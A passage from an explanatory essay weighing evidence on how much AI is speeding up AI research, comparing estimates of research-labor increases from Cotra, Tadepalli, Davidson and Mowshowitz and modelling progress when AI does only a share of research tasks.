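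Doubling the pace of AI progress would require a much larger increase in research labor. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that progress also depends on training compute, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally, labor must rise by the square of that speedup, or four- to ninefold. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that labor must by now have increased about tenfold. In informal polls, Anthropic employees reported a similar 12-fold increase.

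In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) considers such figures implausible. He calculates that if AI made each researcher even seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer to lose 98% of its researchers rather than its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was to give up 40% of their colleagues. Tadepalli calculates that this answer implies AI speeds up their work only about 1.3-fold, and overall progress 1.10- to 1.12-fold.

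He suspects that faster growth in experimental compute explains much of the rest. If this compute grew at twice its usual rate, progress would be about 1.24 times as fast without extra help from AI. He points out that Google DeepMind has caught up with its rivals despite apparently having weaker internal models, which would be surprising if AI assistance already determined who leads.

These objections weaken the case for a tenfold rise in research labor more than they weaken the case that AI is speeding up research. OpenAI's survey answers are also guesses, and they come from a different company. But 1.3-fold and 12-fold increases in labor have very different implications for the feedback loop, and the public evidence cannot rule out either.

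Davidson, who co-wrote the original argument for the loop, also takes a middle position. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he finds strong evidence that AI will soon do all AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating on fixed chips. The speedup is evidence against the most extreme view of compute bottlenecks, in which extra labor barely helps, but it does not test the view that compute will cap progress at several times today's pace. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

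All of this evidence concerns AI research, mostly on tasks with clear answers. Tadepalli notes that automating AI research might not be enough to automate other work, because AI companies may lack the data to train models for other fields. The growth account for biology or history could therefore differ a lot from the one for AI research.

### When people still do some of the tasks

MacAskill and Moorhouse define parity in two ways. In the first, AI can do almost all the thinking that research requires. In the second, AI contributes as much as doubling the number of human researchers would. AI could meet the second definition without meeting the first. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.3, AI that can do only half of all research tasks could double research output, but output could never exceed 2.7 times what people produce alone, however fast AI labor grew.

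The next table shows how much progress AI could bring in a decade if the share of tasks it can do stayed fixed. It assumes unlimited AI labor from the start, human research input growing 4.5% a year, σ = 0.3 and λ = 3/4.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Rise in research input | Years of past progress in the first decade |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7-fold | 18 |
| 90% | 27-fold | 52 |
| 99% | 720-fold | 122 |

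A century of progress in a decade would require AI to do about 98% of research tasks. The requirement would fall to 94% if AI work could replace human work more easily (σ = 0.5), and rise to 99.6% if it could not replace human work at all. These figures would be higher if they included delays from equipment and experiments.

Research input can also keep growing if AI steadily takes over more tasks. With a constant number of human researchers, plentiful AI labor and σ at 0.3, the share of tasks left to people would have to fall about 3% a year to sustain the past rate of progress. Sustaining ten times that rate would require the share to fall 27% a year, which would take it from half of all tasks to about 2% in a decade. For research input to grow fivefold a year along with AI labor, the share would have to fall 68% a year.
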